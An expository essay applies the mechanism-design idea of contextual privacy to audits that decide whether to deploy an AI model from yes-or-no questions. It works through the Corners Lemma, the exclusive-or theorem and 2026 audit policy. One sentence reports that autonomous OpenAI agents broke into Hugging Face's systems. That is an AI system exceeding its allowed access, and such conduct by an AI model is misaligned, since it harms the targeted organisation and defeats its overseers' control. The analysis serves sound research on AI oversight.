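# Minimal-disclosure safety audits: deciding whether to deploy an AI model from yes-or-no answers

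## What a minimal-disclosure safety audit would be

A minimal-disclosure safety audit is a hypothetical procedure for deciding whether a company may deploy an AI model. An overseer asks yes-or-no questions of the organisations that hold the relevant facts, and stops as soon as the answers settle the decision. Ideally, the overseer learns only the verdict and the facts needed to reach it. The organisations do not hand over trade secrets, test logs or the model itself.

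The idea borrows from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people who hold private information. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) identifies which decisions someone can reach by questioning people one at a time without learning anything unnecessary. It covers auctions, the assignment of objects to people and the matching of students to schools. A decision to deploy or refuse a model has the same structure, because someone must decide using information held by several other parties who would rather not disclose everything they know.

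An overseer can easily run a safety audit this way with a single truthful party. The overseer asks whether the party's facts permit deployment, and the answer carries exactly as much information as the decision does. With several parties the method mostly fails, even if all of them are truthful. Most of the results that Haupt and Hitzig prove for one-at-a-time questioning are negative, and the most natural safety rule, under which every party must pass, is among the rules that fail. One exception is an auction where the price falls until somebody calls out, because the seller learns only the winner's bid and that everyone else would have bid less.

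That failure is a matter of proof, but it may not be the most worrying one. If three parties each answer one question, the overseer learns at most three yes-or-no facts, far less than the files an auditor might otherwise collect. The practical problems look harder. A developer that wants to deploy has a reason to say yes whatever the facts are. Someone has to measure whether a model is too capable, since the answer can't simply be looked up. And an overseer can ask only about dangers it has already thought of.

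### Why developers withhold, and why an overseer might prefer not to know

AI companies resist giving auditors access to their models mainly on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* An auditor can do damage even without access to the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training and on which its behaviour depends. Goyal and colleagues note that people who could only send a model queries and read its replies have reverse engineered its characteristics, extracted training data, trained a cheaper imitation on its outputs ("distillation"), and got around its safeguards.

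Other reasons to limit disclosure concern documents about the model more than the model itself. A precise account of how a model helps attackers is of some use to them. A plaintiff's lawyer would want any internal test result showing that a company knew of a hazard, and people have already filed many lawsuits over harms they attribute to chatbots. Developers may also want to keep information from rivals, since an auditor may work for several developers in turn, and a cloud company that hosts one firm's model may be training a competing one.

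Some of this reluctance is surely self-serving. A company that fears an embarrassing finding can cite trade secrecy as easily as one with a real secret, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. A narrow audit makes this excuse much harder to defend, because the overseer asks only for the facts the decision depends on, and the developer must explain how a yes or a no would reveal its trade secrets.

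An overseer also has reasons, though less obvious ones, to want less information. If an agency collects the weights and safety files of every leading developer, its archive becomes a more valuable target for thieves than any single developer's files. Holding this information also creates legal risk. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and a private auditor will normally have signed a confidentiality agreement that the developer can enforce in court. And if an accident happens after a warning sign went unread in an auditor's archive, the auditor will have to explain why nobody read it.

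The remaining reason to limit disclosure is that an overseer may be tempted to use information for purposes other than the one it was collected for, and the people who supply the information know this. Haupt and Hitzig cite Texas's lawsuit against Google, which alleges that the company used bidders' information against them. A government that receives a powerful model early in order to vet it could also use the model for its own purposes, and a test report written for a safety decision could also inform a purchasing decision or a prosecution. Developers who expect this will slant what they report, so an overseer that can show it never learned the sensitive information may get better answers to the questions it does ask.

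One objection to such an audit is that people notice things they were not looking for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who by his own count has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. His remedy is to let auditors talk openly with the staff who built the system, so his remark does not support limiting them to a fixed tree of yes-or-no questions.

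### What the auditor learns and what the public hears

People arguing about secrecy in audits often fail to distinguish what the auditor learns from what the auditor or the company later tells everyone else. Either disclosure can be large while the other is small.

In a proposal published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, Krywko reports, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves a right to redact at the outset has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects commercial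 and political considerations to determine what is redacted.

Both objections are about the published report. The developer's disclosure to the evaluators would be far from minimal, because they would see nearly everything. Redacting the report therefore cannot help a developer who is worried about what the evaluators see.

The American government's vetting of models shows the same gap between what officials see and what outsiders hear. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which federal officials may examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). The framework was not public. In September a group of advocates urged the President to release it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI)'s *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process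 that gives the government priority access. They complained that citizens could not find out how officials would judge the models, not that officials would learn too much about them.

A minimal audit limits what the auditor learns, and the mechanism-design theory is about that disclosure alone. What the public should hear is a further choice. An overseer that received three yeses could print all three, or print only the word "deploy". Printing everything would be easier than it is today, because there would be so little to redact, and readers would see from the list of questions what the audit had covered. The coverage of an audit matters a good deal to those who rely on it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement of the system. (She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in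 the matter, but the point is sound.)

No procedure can hide what follows from the verdict. If the rule requires every party to pass and the public hears "refuse", it knows that at least one party failed. A party that knows it passed can work out that at least one of the others failed.

### Parties, types and questions

The theory has its own vocabulary, which is easiest to learn on an example. Suppose that a model may go into use only if each of three organisations can truthfully say yes to one question:

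- The developer, which trained the model: "is it below the capability limit?" The limit is a level of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, above which nobody may deploy.
- The cloud host, on whose machines the model runs: "are the weights secured?" That is, protected well enough against theft.
- The provider, the company that offers the model to customers: "is monitoring running?" Monitoring here means software that watches how people use the model and flags misuse.

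The *overseer* (or auditor) is whoever asks the questions and either decides whether to deploy the model or advises on that decision. Each of the three organisations is a *party*, meaning anyone with private information that the decision depends on. A party's *type* is the standard term for all the relevant private information it holds. For example, the developer's type might be its full results on a hundred dangerous tasks, and the host's type might be a complete description of its defences.

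A *decision rule* is a function that takes the types of all the parties and returns an outcome. In the example, each type reduces to a yes or a no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The rule returns "deploy" for three yeses and "refuse" for the other seven combinations.

An *individual question* is a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on only one party's type. "Did the model solve fewer than 60 of the hundred tasks?" is an individual question to the developer, but "Do at least two of you pass?" is not, because no single party could answer it. The wording of an individual question determines much of what leaks. If the limit is 60 tasks, an overseer that asks for the score can tell a model that solved 20 from one that solved 50, a difference that never affects the decision. Asking only whether the score is below 60 leads to the same decision without this leak.

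A *protocol* is the tree of questions that the overseer follows, in which each question may depend on the earlier answers. In the obvious protocol for the example, the overseer asks the developer first, then the host, then the provider. If any of them says no, the overseer refuses and stops asking.

This is economical, but it can reveal more than the decision requires. Suppose the developer says yes and the host then says no. The host's answer is enough for a refusal by itself, but the overseer has already learned that the model is below the capability limit. The outcome would have been the same if the developer had said no. The developer's answer is therefore a *surplus disclosure*: it lets the overseer tell apart two types of a party that give the same outcome when the other parties' types are fixed. Asking the host first only shifts the problem to the host.

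So far we have assumed that the parties are truthful, and much depends on that assumption. Haupt and Hitzig distinguish two ways of reading a protocol. On the first, the parties have already submitted complete reports by some secure means, such as tamper-evident envelopes, and the protocol determines which parts the decision-maker opens. Each party then has the same incentives as if it had revealed everything in a single report. On the second, the parties answer live, so a party may learn something from being asked a question at all and may adjust its answer. In the example, a provider that hears from the overseer can infer that the other two have passed and that its own answer will decide the matter. Haupt and Hitzig leave incentives under live questioning outside the scope of their paper, but an audit has to account for them.

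### The setting in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor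 by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

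The accord thus creates auditors before anyone has settled what they should decide. Their task is to assess whether controls work, which does not settle whether a model should be deployed. Without a rule for making that decision, no one can tell which facts are unnecessary for it. The accord also does not define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires, as Desai complains. Much will presumably depend on the contracts the six companies sign with their auditors.

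No published audit scheme appears to build on the mechanism-design result. Goyal and colleagues reviewed earlier research on AI audits in November 2026, covering levels of model access, standard reporting formats, tests for unfairness, and ways to catch manipulation and lies, but no scheme that derives its questions from the decision they are meant to settle. Existing limits on what auditors may ask come from agreements instead. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigation kept to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report. Such an agreement does not guarantee that the answers will be enough to decide anything.

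## A formal test for asking more than the decision needs

*Contextually Private Mechanisms* gives an exact test for whether a protocol discloses more than it must, once the parties, their possible types and the decision rule are fixed. Haupt and Hitzig call a protocol that passes *contextually private*, and they use the same term for a decision rule that has at least one passing protocol. In *Contextual Privacy*, a conference poster, Haupt and Hitzig (2022) write that such a mechanism "only elicits what it needs to know". The formal definition makes "needs" precise, in ways that are sometimes surprising.

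### The model and the definition

A *profile* is a list of types, one for each party. The overseer knows the decision rule and which profiles are possible, but not which one is true.

At the top of the protocol's tree, every profile is still possible. Each question splits the remaining profiles into groups, one for each answer, and the overseer follows the branch for the answer it gets. It may stop as soon as all the remaining profiles give the same outcome. The point where it stops is an *end node*, and the overseer cannot tell apart the profiles left there.

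In the deployment example, if the developer says no, four of the eight profiles remain, and all four lead to refusal. If the developer says yes and the host says no, two profiles remain, and both lead to refusal. If both say yes, the two remaining profiles differ only in the provider's answer, so asking the provider separates them. The tree therefore has four end nodes, containing four, two, one and one profiles.

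Now write θᵢ for the type of party i, θ₋ᵢ for the types of all the other parties, and φ for the decision rule. A protocol is contextually private if, for every party i and every two profiles (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) and (θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) that finish at different end nodes,

φ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≠ φ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ).

If two situations differ only in one party's type and the overseer ends up able to tell them apart, the situations must have different outcomes.

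The protocol in the deployment example fails the test because two profiles that differ only in the developer's type finish at different end nodes, even though both lead to a refusal. In the first, (yes, no, yes), only the host falls short. In the second, (no, no, yes), the developer does too.

This comparison counts against the protocol whichever of the two profiles is true. If it is (no, no, yes), the developer says no and the overseer stops without learning that the host would also have said no. The developer's answer was still a surplus disclosure, so an overseer can't defend a question by saying that the answer might have mattered. Haupt and Hitzig describe this in terms of explanations, where the overseer must justify learning a fact about one party by pointing to a combination of the other parties' types under which that fact changes the outcome. The protocol passes only if every combination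 the overseer could point to would be a legitimate justification.

Haupt and Hitzig first posted the paper in December 2021 and most recently revised it in December 2025, and its content differs between versions. The pass-or-fail definition above, the example that follows and the treatment of the descending auction come from the August 2022 version. Later versions keep the same idea of a violation but focus on comparing protocols that all have some violations, which is more useful when no protocol passes.

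### Two people and two objects

Haupt and Hitzig introduce the test with a small allocation problem. Two parties, 1 and 2, are to receive one object each, A or B. A party's type is the object it prefers. The rule gives both parties what they want if it can. If both want A, party 1 gets it, and if both want B, party 2 gets it. That produces only two different outcomes:

| | Party 2 wants A | Party 2 wants B |
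|---|---|---|
| Party 1 wants A | 1 gets A, 2 gets B | 1 gets A, 2 gets B |
| Party 1 wants B | 1 gets B, 2 gets A | 1 gets A, 2 gets B |

Suppose the overseer first asks party 1 whether it wants A. A yes settles the outcome, because both cells in the top row are the same. A no leaves the bottom row, where the outcomes differ, so the overseer must also ask party 2. If party 2 wants B, party 1 gets A. But both cells in the right-hand column give party 1 A whichever object it prefers, so the overseer did not need to learn party 1's preference.

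Starting with party 2 doesn't help. If party 2 wants B, the overseer can stop, since the right-hand column has a single outcome. If party 2 wants A, the overseer must ask party 1, and if party 1 also wants A, it turns out that party 2's preference made no difference. Every protocol has to begin with one of these two questions, so no protocol of individual questions passes. (The 2022 text attributes the surplus disclosure in the first protocol to party 2. It is party 1's, but the conclusion stands.)

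The trouble arises because three cells in the table are alike and one is different. A deployment rule that requires two parties to both pass has the same pattern.

### Two rules that pass

A small change to the allocation rule removes the problem. Party 1 takes the object it prefers, and party 2 gets the other one. This is the simplest case of a *serial dictatorship*, in which the parties choose in a fixed order from the objects that remain.

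Suppose there are three parties and three objects, A, B and C, and party 1 takes B. Party 2 then chooses between A and C, and party 3 gets the last object without answering any questions. The overseer can find out each choice with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is B your favourite?" It never learns how party 1 ranks A against C, or where party 2 would have placed B. Each party could have any of six rankings, which makes 216 profiles, but the tree has only six end nodes, one for each way of handing out the objects.

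Each answer matters because it determines what the party giving it receives. If only party 2's ranking changes, party 1 still takes B, and party 2 still chooses between A and C. The overseer can tell party 2's two rankings apart only if party 2 chooses differently, which changes the allocation. Party 2 is called *pivotal* because a different answer from it would change the outcome.

The other rule that passes is the first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. It passes if the seller starts from a high price and lowers it in steps, asking the bidders in a fixed order at each step whether they will pay that price. Suppose three bidders are willing to bid 4, 7 and 5, and the price starts at 10. All three say no at 10, 9 and 8. At 7 the first bidder says no and the second says yes, which ends the sale. The seller learns that the winning bid is 7, but learns only that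 the first bidder's bid was below 7 and the third's was no higher than 7.

Each of those answers affected the outcome. If the third bidder had said yes at 8, it would have won and paid 8. If the second had said no at 7, the object would have gone to someone else or sold for less. A bid of 6 instead of 5 from the third bidder would not have changed the sale, and the seller cannot tell those two bids apart. If the same seller collected sealed bids and read them all, it would fail the test even with the same decision rule, because it would see every losing bid.

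Of the seven well-known rules for auctions and allocation on Haupt and Hitzig's poster, only these two passed with individual questions. Both have exactly one end node for each outcome, so two profiles at different end nodes always have different outcomes, which guarantees a pass.

A protocol can also pass with more end nodes than outcomes, and the overseer may then learn a good deal. Suppose two laboratories test the same model, and the outcome is "accept" if their verdicts agree and "test again" if they differ. The overseer has to ask both laboratories and ends up knowing both verdicts. Neither verdict is surplus, because a different verdict from either laboratory would have changed the outcome. The formal test checks whether each disclosed fact was relevant, but does not limit how many facts the overseer collects.

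Differential privacy, the best-known formal standard for protecting personal data, requires that changing one person's data barely change the probability of any result, which usually means adding random noise. Haupt and Hitzig point out that, applied to mechanism design, it limits how much a party's information can influence the outcome, whereas their own test allows disclosure precisely when the information does influence it. Under differential privacy, when one party's type changes, the probability of any result may change by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter of the standard. With ε = 0.1, a rule that refused a safe model 1% of the time could refuse a dangerous one at most about 1.1% of the time, if the two cases differed only in one party's type. That makes differential privacy unsuitable for a safety decision, although it might suit the statistics that an agency publishes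 about many audits.

### One developer, or several with separate licences

Suppose a single developer holds all the relevant information. However complicated the decision rule is, the overseer can decide by asking one question, "Does your information fall in the set where deployment is allowed?" This protocol has two end nodes, one for each outcome, so it passes the test.

This score is perfect, but it means little, because the developer has to measure its own model, apply the rule to the results and report the verdict. The overseer contributes only the rule. This is close to self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its own product meets a standard. The overseer reaches the right decision if the developer is honest and competent, but nothing in the answer would show whether it is.

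Worse, an obvious improvement also fails the test. An overseer might prefer to ask the developer separately whether the model is below the capability limit, whether the weights are secure and whether monitoring is running. If it asks these questions in turn and stops at the first no, it can distinguish a developer that failed on capability from one that failed on security. Both developers are refused, so the protocol fails the test. With a single party there are no other types to hold fixed, and the definition simply requires one end node per outcome, so learning any reason for a refusal counts as learning more than the decision needs.

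The overseer can partly avoid this problem by asking the combined question first and, if the answer is yes, asking about capability, security and monitoring separately. When the rule requires all three, a truthful yes to the combined question already implies the other answers, so the overseer learns nothing new and the protocol still passes. The separate answers give the overseer three specific statements to which it can later hold the developer. If the answer to the combined question is no, the overseer would have to stop asking. That seems a bad place to stop for an overseer that wants to help a developer fix its model, and I doubt many would accept it in practice.

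Having several developers causes no difficulty if each applies for its own licence and each licence depends only on that applicant's information. The outcome is then a list of who got a licence, so three applicants give eight possible lists. The overseer asks each applicant the one combined question. Changing one applicant's answer changes whether that applicant gets a licence, and so changes the list.

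Limiting the number of licences need not change this. Suppose that only two are available and the overseer works through a fixed queue, asking each developer whether it qualifies and stopping after two yeses, so that it never questions those further back. Each answer decides whether the developer who gave it gets a licence, as in a serial dictatorship. The difficulty starts when one party's information affects another party's outcome, as it normally does when a developer, a host and a provider all contribute to the safety of one model.

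### How the description of the outcome changes the verdict

In the deployment example, the protocol that asks the developer, then the host, then the provider fails the test because different failures lead to the same outcome, "refuse". Suppose the government now requires an official refusal to name the first party, in that order, that failed. There are then four outcomes: deploy, refuse because of the developer, refuse because of the host, and refuse because of the provider.

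The tree has four end nodes, one for each of these, so the same protocol now passes. The profiles (yes, no, yes) and (no, no, yes), which caused the earlier failure, now have different outcomes because one refusal names the host and the other names the developer. Only the official description of a refusal has changed, and the overseer still asks the same questions and learns exactly as much as before.

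The overseer has to ask its questions in an order that fits what a refusal must report. If it asked the host first, it would still need to ask the developer, since a refusal must name the developer if the developer failed. Whenever the developer did fail, the host's answer would have been unnecessary.

Haupt and Hitzig give an extreme example of this dependence, an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays a price that is different for every possible profile of bids. Every profile then has its own outcome, so every protocol passes, even one that collects all the bids in full. To exclude such cases, they consider only auctions where the price depends on a bid of a given rank, such as the highest or the second highest. Of the standard auctions of this kind that give the object to the bidder who values it most, only the first-price auction passes. For assigning pupils to schools, they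 obtain a passing protocol by counting each school's admission cutoff as part of the outcome, though the protocol also needs more complex questions than individual ones.

Even the first-price auction passes the test only because of how its outcome is described. Suppose a government has one place on a secure computing cluster and gives it to the developer with the highest safety score. It could call out scores from 100 downwards until some developer says yes. If the outcome is the winner's name and score, this is the descending auction again, and it passes. If the outcome is the winner's name alone, it fails, because the government can tell whether the winner scored 92 or 91, even though the developer could have won with either score.

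An overseer could exploit this to make almost any question look necessary, by writing whatever it wanted to know into the decision. The formula can't prevent this, because it takes the list of outcomes as given. Someone has to settle that list before anyone drafts the questions, and justify it on other grounds. A sensible criterion would be to include a detail only if it affects what happens next. For example, if the party named in a refusal must repair the fault before anyone can apply again, its name belongs in the outcome. Adding the name to the refusal doesn't justify disclosing it if it would only be kept on file.

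### Live questions and sealed envelopes

The definition depends only on which profiles the overseer can tell apart at the end. A protocol therefore gets the same result whether the parties answer live or the overseer opens answers they wrote down beforehand. Haupt and Hitzig call the first case the communication perspective and the second the access perspective.

In the access perspective, each party seals its answer to each possible question in a separate envelope. The overseer opens envelopes one by one, following the tree, and returns the rest unopened. In the auction above, three bidders and ten possible prices make thirty envelopes. The seller opens all nine for the prices 10, 9 and 8 and two for 7, then returns the other nineteen. Each bidder can check what the seller has learned by seeing which envelopes come back unopened. Under live questioning, a party can check this without envelopes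 by remembering what it was asked.

That checkability is a large part of the reason for restricting the overseer to such simple questions. Cryptographic methods can in principle hide far more, but Haupt and Hitzig argue that they cost time and computing power, and that people who don't understand them may not feel protected by them. They cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp's users believed the company's claim that it encrypts their messages from end to end. For a digital version of the envelopes they suggest file-monitoring software such as SolarWinds or Tripwire. (In 2020 it emerged that intruders had used a SolarWinds update to get into American government networks, so the parties would need some reason to trust the seal.)

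In a safety audit that uses envelopes, the developer, the host and the provider must all establish their answers in advance, even if the developer's no ends the audit at once. With live questions, that no would spare the host and the provider the work. An unopened envelope may also be less private than it looks, because the party that gets it back then has a written admission that a court could demand.

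The parties may also learn about one another, but the test does not count this. In a live descending auction, everyone hears the final price, so each losing bidder learns the winning bid. A seller that opened sealed bids in private could conceal that price from the losers, but both protocols would get the same verdict.

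## Why a rule that every party must pass fails the test

Leave the provider out of the deployment example for a moment. The overseer deploys the model only if the developer is below the capability limit and the host has secured the weights:

| | Host passes | Host fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer passes | deploy | refuse |
| Developer fails | refuse | refuse |

If the overseer asks the developer first and the host then fails, the overseer did not need to know that the developer had passed. Asking the host first only reverses the roles. Every protocol of individual questions makes a surplus disclosure when three corners of such a square are alike and the fourth is different.

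### The Corners Lemma

Cryptographers know this fact as the Corners Lemma. Take two types of one party, a and a′, and two types of another, b and b′, and hold everyone else's type fixed. That gives a square of four profiles. If the decision rule φ has a contextually private protocol of individual questions, then

φ(a, b) = φ(a, b′) = φ(a′, b) = x implies φ(a′, b′) = x.

To prove this, suppose the fourth corner had a different outcome. The overseer could not stop while all four profiles were still possible, so it would eventually have to ask a question that separates some of them. Consider the first such question.

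- If it goes to the party with types a and a′, it separates (a, b) from (a′, b). Both have outcome x, so the answer is a surplus disclosure.
- If it goes to the party with types b and b′, it separates (a, b) from (a, b′), which also share the outcome x.
- It cannot go to anyone else, because everyone else has the same type in all four corners.

The protocol therefore fails whichever party the overseer consults. The proof holds for any number of questions, however they depend on earlier answers.

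The lemma predates its use in economics. Chor, Geréb-Graus and Kushilevitz (1994), in *On the Structure of the Privacy Hierarchy*, state it for parties who compute something together by exchanging messages, without an overseer, and credit it to earlier work by Chor and Kushilevitz. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* derives it as a special case of a result about which parties are pivotal. Suppose that changing several parties' types together would change the outcome, but changing any one of them alone would not. Then every protocol of individual questions makes a surplus disclosure about at least one of these parties in that situation.

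In the deployment example, if the developer and the host both fail, the application would still be rejected if only one of them had passed, but it would be approved if both had. Whichever of them the overseer asks first has therefore admitted a failure that made no difference. That seems worse than the case where the developer passes and the host fails, since few developers would mind an overseer knowing that they had passed.

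Under this rule, an audit that ends in "deploy" discloses no surplus information, however many parties the overseer questions. When everyone passes, each party is pivotal because any one of them could have caused a refusal by failing.

Rules that require consent have the same structure. Haupt and Hitzig consider owners who may exchange houses under a rule that nobody may end up worse off and every beneficial exchange must happen. Two owners then swap only if each prefers the other's house. If both prefer their own, a change in one owner's preference alone would not lead to a swap, so the overseer learns something about one of them that it did not need to know.

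### Inseparable types

A rule can satisfy the Corners Lemma and still fail. Suppose a developer's model has low, medium or high capability, a host's security is weak, fair or strong, and a regulator issues one of five licences, A to E. (The licences are artificial, but they show the difficulty.)

| | Weak security | Fair security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | A | A | B |
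| Medium capability | C | E | B |
| High capability | C | D | D |

No letter appears more than twice, so no square has three equal corners. Yet the overseer has no safe first question. Any informative question to the developer must separate low from medium capability, or medium from high. Neither separation is safe, because low and medium both get licence B if security is strong, and medium and high both get C if it is weak. Questions to the host are also unsafe, because weak and fair security both get A at low capability, and fair and strong both get D at high capability.

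Haupt and Hitzig turn this into a complete test. They call two types of a party *directly inseparable* if, for some combination of the other parties' types, both give the same outcome. Two types are *inseparable* if a chain of directly inseparable types connects them. In the example, low and high capability never give the same outcome, but they are inseparable because each is directly inseparable from medium capability.

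Now choose some types for each party and take every combination of them, which gives a *block* of profiles. A rule fails the test exactly when it has a block with both of these properties:

1. The outcome is not the same throughout the block.
2. For each party, all of its types in the block are inseparable, counting only connections inside the block.

One direction of the proof resembles the proof of the Corners Lemma. The overseer must eventually split the block, and the first question that does so divides one party's types into two groups. A chain connects those types, so at least one direct connection runs between the groups. The overseer has therefore distinguished between two types that can give the same outcome.

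For the other direction, suppose there is no such block. The overseer begins with all the profiles. If they don't all have the same outcome, some party's types fall into at least two unconnected groups. The overseer can safely ask that party which group it is in, because types from different groups never give the same outcome. The remaining profiles again form a block, so the overseer repeats the step until all remaining profiles have the same outcome.

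A regulator could run this procedure on a draft rule before questioning anyone. The procedure either produces a protocol that passes or stops at a block that proves no such protocol exists.

### All sixteen rules for two yes-or-no facts

With two parties and one yes-or-no fact each, there are four possible profiles and so 2⁴ = 16 possible deployment rules. The number of profiles that lead to "deploy" determines which rules pass:

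| Profiles that lead to "deploy" | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never deploy | Passes |
| 1 | Deploy only if both pass; only if both fail; only if the developer passes and the host fails; only if the host passes and the developer fails | All four fail |
| 2 | Deploy if the developer passes; if the developer fails; if the host passes; if the host fails; if exactly one passes; if both or neither pass | All six pass |
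| 3 | Deploy unless both fail; unless both pass; unless the developer passes and the host fails; unless the host passes and the developer fails | All four fail |
| 4 | Always deploy | Passes |

When one or three profiles lead to "deploy", three corners of the square share an outcome and the fourth differs, so the Corners Lemma excludes the rule. The other eight rules all have protocols that pass. The two constant rules need no questions, and the four that depend on one party's answer need one question. For "exactly one" and "both or neither", the overseer must ask both parties, but these rules still pass because changing either answer would reverse the outcome.

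Under the rule "deploy unless both fail", one pass is enough. This rule might apply where either of two safeguards would suffice, such as a filter on the developer's side and another on the host's. The overseer learns more than it needs to when it approves a model and both filters work. It did not need to know about the filter it asked about first, because the other was enough.

A regulator is unlikely to want any of the eight two-party rules that pass. Six ignore at least one party. "Exactly one" refuses a model when both parties are safe, and "both or neither" deploys it when both are dangerous.

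### The general result for yes-or-no outcomes

More parties and more detailed types do not improve matters. In general, a rule with two outcomes passes if and only if it has the form

φ(θ) = c ⊕ f₁(θ₁) ⊕ f₂(θ₂) ⊕ … ⊕ fₙ(θₙ).

Here "deploy" is 1, "refuse" is 0, c is a constant, and each fᵢ reduces one party's type to a single bit. The symbol ⊕ is *exclusive-or*, which gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Chor and Kushilevitz announced the underlying theorem in 1989, for parties who compute among themselves, and published it in full in *A zero-one law for Boolean privacy* (1991).

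The Corners Lemma gives a short proof for an overseer who asks individual questions. If a rule passes, every square must contain an even number of "deploy" corners. Changing one party's type from a to a′ therefore reverses the outcome for both of the other party's types or for neither. This holds whichever other party is chosen, so whether the change reverses the outcome does not depend on anyone else's type. Each party's type can then be reduced to one bit, which records whether switching to it from a fixed starting type reverses the outcome. The outcome depends only on whether the number of reversals is odd or even.

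Conversely, every rule of this form passes. The overseer asks each party for its bit, and a change in any bit changes the outcome.

Such rules quickly become rare as the number of parties grows. If each of n parties holds one yes-or-no fact, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ of them have this form. That is 8 of 16 for two parties, 16 of 256 for three, and 32 of 65,536 for four.

The cryptographers' setting differs from an audit. Their parties can flip coins and send one another private messages, and a protocol succeeds if no coalition up to a given size learns more than the result and its own members' data imply. Chor and colleagues recall that every function on finite data, including "all must pass", has such a protocol if fewer than half the parties can collude. The exclusive-or condition applies when coalitions of half the parties or more are possible. For functions with more than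 two outcomes, Kreitz (2011), in *A Zero-One Law for Secure Multi-Party Computation with Ternary Outputs*, still described the size of coalition that a protocol can withstand as an open problem. The overseer's problem is simpler, and inseparable types are enough to answer it for any finite number of outcomes.

### What this leaves for safety rules

If better safety never turns a yes into a no, then a rule that passes the test can depend on only one party. This follows from the theorem, but neither Haupt and Hitzig nor the cryptographers make the deduction.

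To see why, suppose that a rule passes and depends on both the developer and the host. Some improvement by the developer then changes the outcome, and by the theorem it does so whatever the host's type. But the outcome also depends on the host. Before the developer improves, therefore, some type of the host gives "deploy" and another gives "refuse". Take the one that gives "deploy". The developer's improvement must change the outcome, and the only other outcome is "refuse", so better safety has turned a yes into a no. (The argument assumes that each party has a best possible type, such as a model that solves none of the dangerous tasks.)

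For three parties with one yes-or-no fact each, there are 20 rules under which a safer answer never changes the decision from deploying to not deploying. Five of them pass the test: always deploy, never deploy, and follow the developer, the host or the provider alone. The other fifteen fail, including "all must pass", "one is enough" and majority voting. Majority voting fails because, once one party has voted yes, a yes from either of the others is enough.

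A sensible regulator would keep the host's security in the deployment rule, even though dropping it would give a perfect score for privacy. Someone will then disclose a surplus fact, and the regulator can decide who by choosing the order of the questions. Another option is to use pooled questions, which show how many parties failed but not which ones. The theorem does show that wording the individual questions more carefully is not enough.

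### When the decision depends on a rival

A decision to deploy a model can depend on more than the developer's own safety. As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or by implication, to competitors' models when assessing risk.

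OpenAI's version was the most explicit. OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind could adjust security levels if its model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

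Microsoft, Amazon and Meta used a different kind of comparison. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download, and Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Meta has since issued a second version of its framework, so the 2025 wording may no longer be its policy. Comparison with a freely available model raises no problem here, because an overseer can test that model without asking its developer anything.

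OpenAI's kind of clause is harder, since the rival's safeguards are partly secret. Suppose an outside overseer had to apply a simplified version of it, under which an applicant may deploy with reduced safeguards only if a rival has already released a comparable model with weaker ones:

| | Rival's safeguards are weaker | Rival's safeguards are not weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant has full safeguards | deploy | deploy |
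| Applicant has reduced safeguards | deploy | refuse |

This is a "one is enough" rule, and it fails even though a rival's improvement can turn the applicant's yes into a no. It fails because the deduction about safety rules also holds when one party's improvement always helps the applicant and another's always hurts.

Whatever questions the audit asks, the verdict also reveals information about the rival. An applicant that knows its own safeguards are reduced and hears "deploy" can infer that the rival's are even weaker. The rival would have good reason to object, especially since its answer had just helped a competitor.

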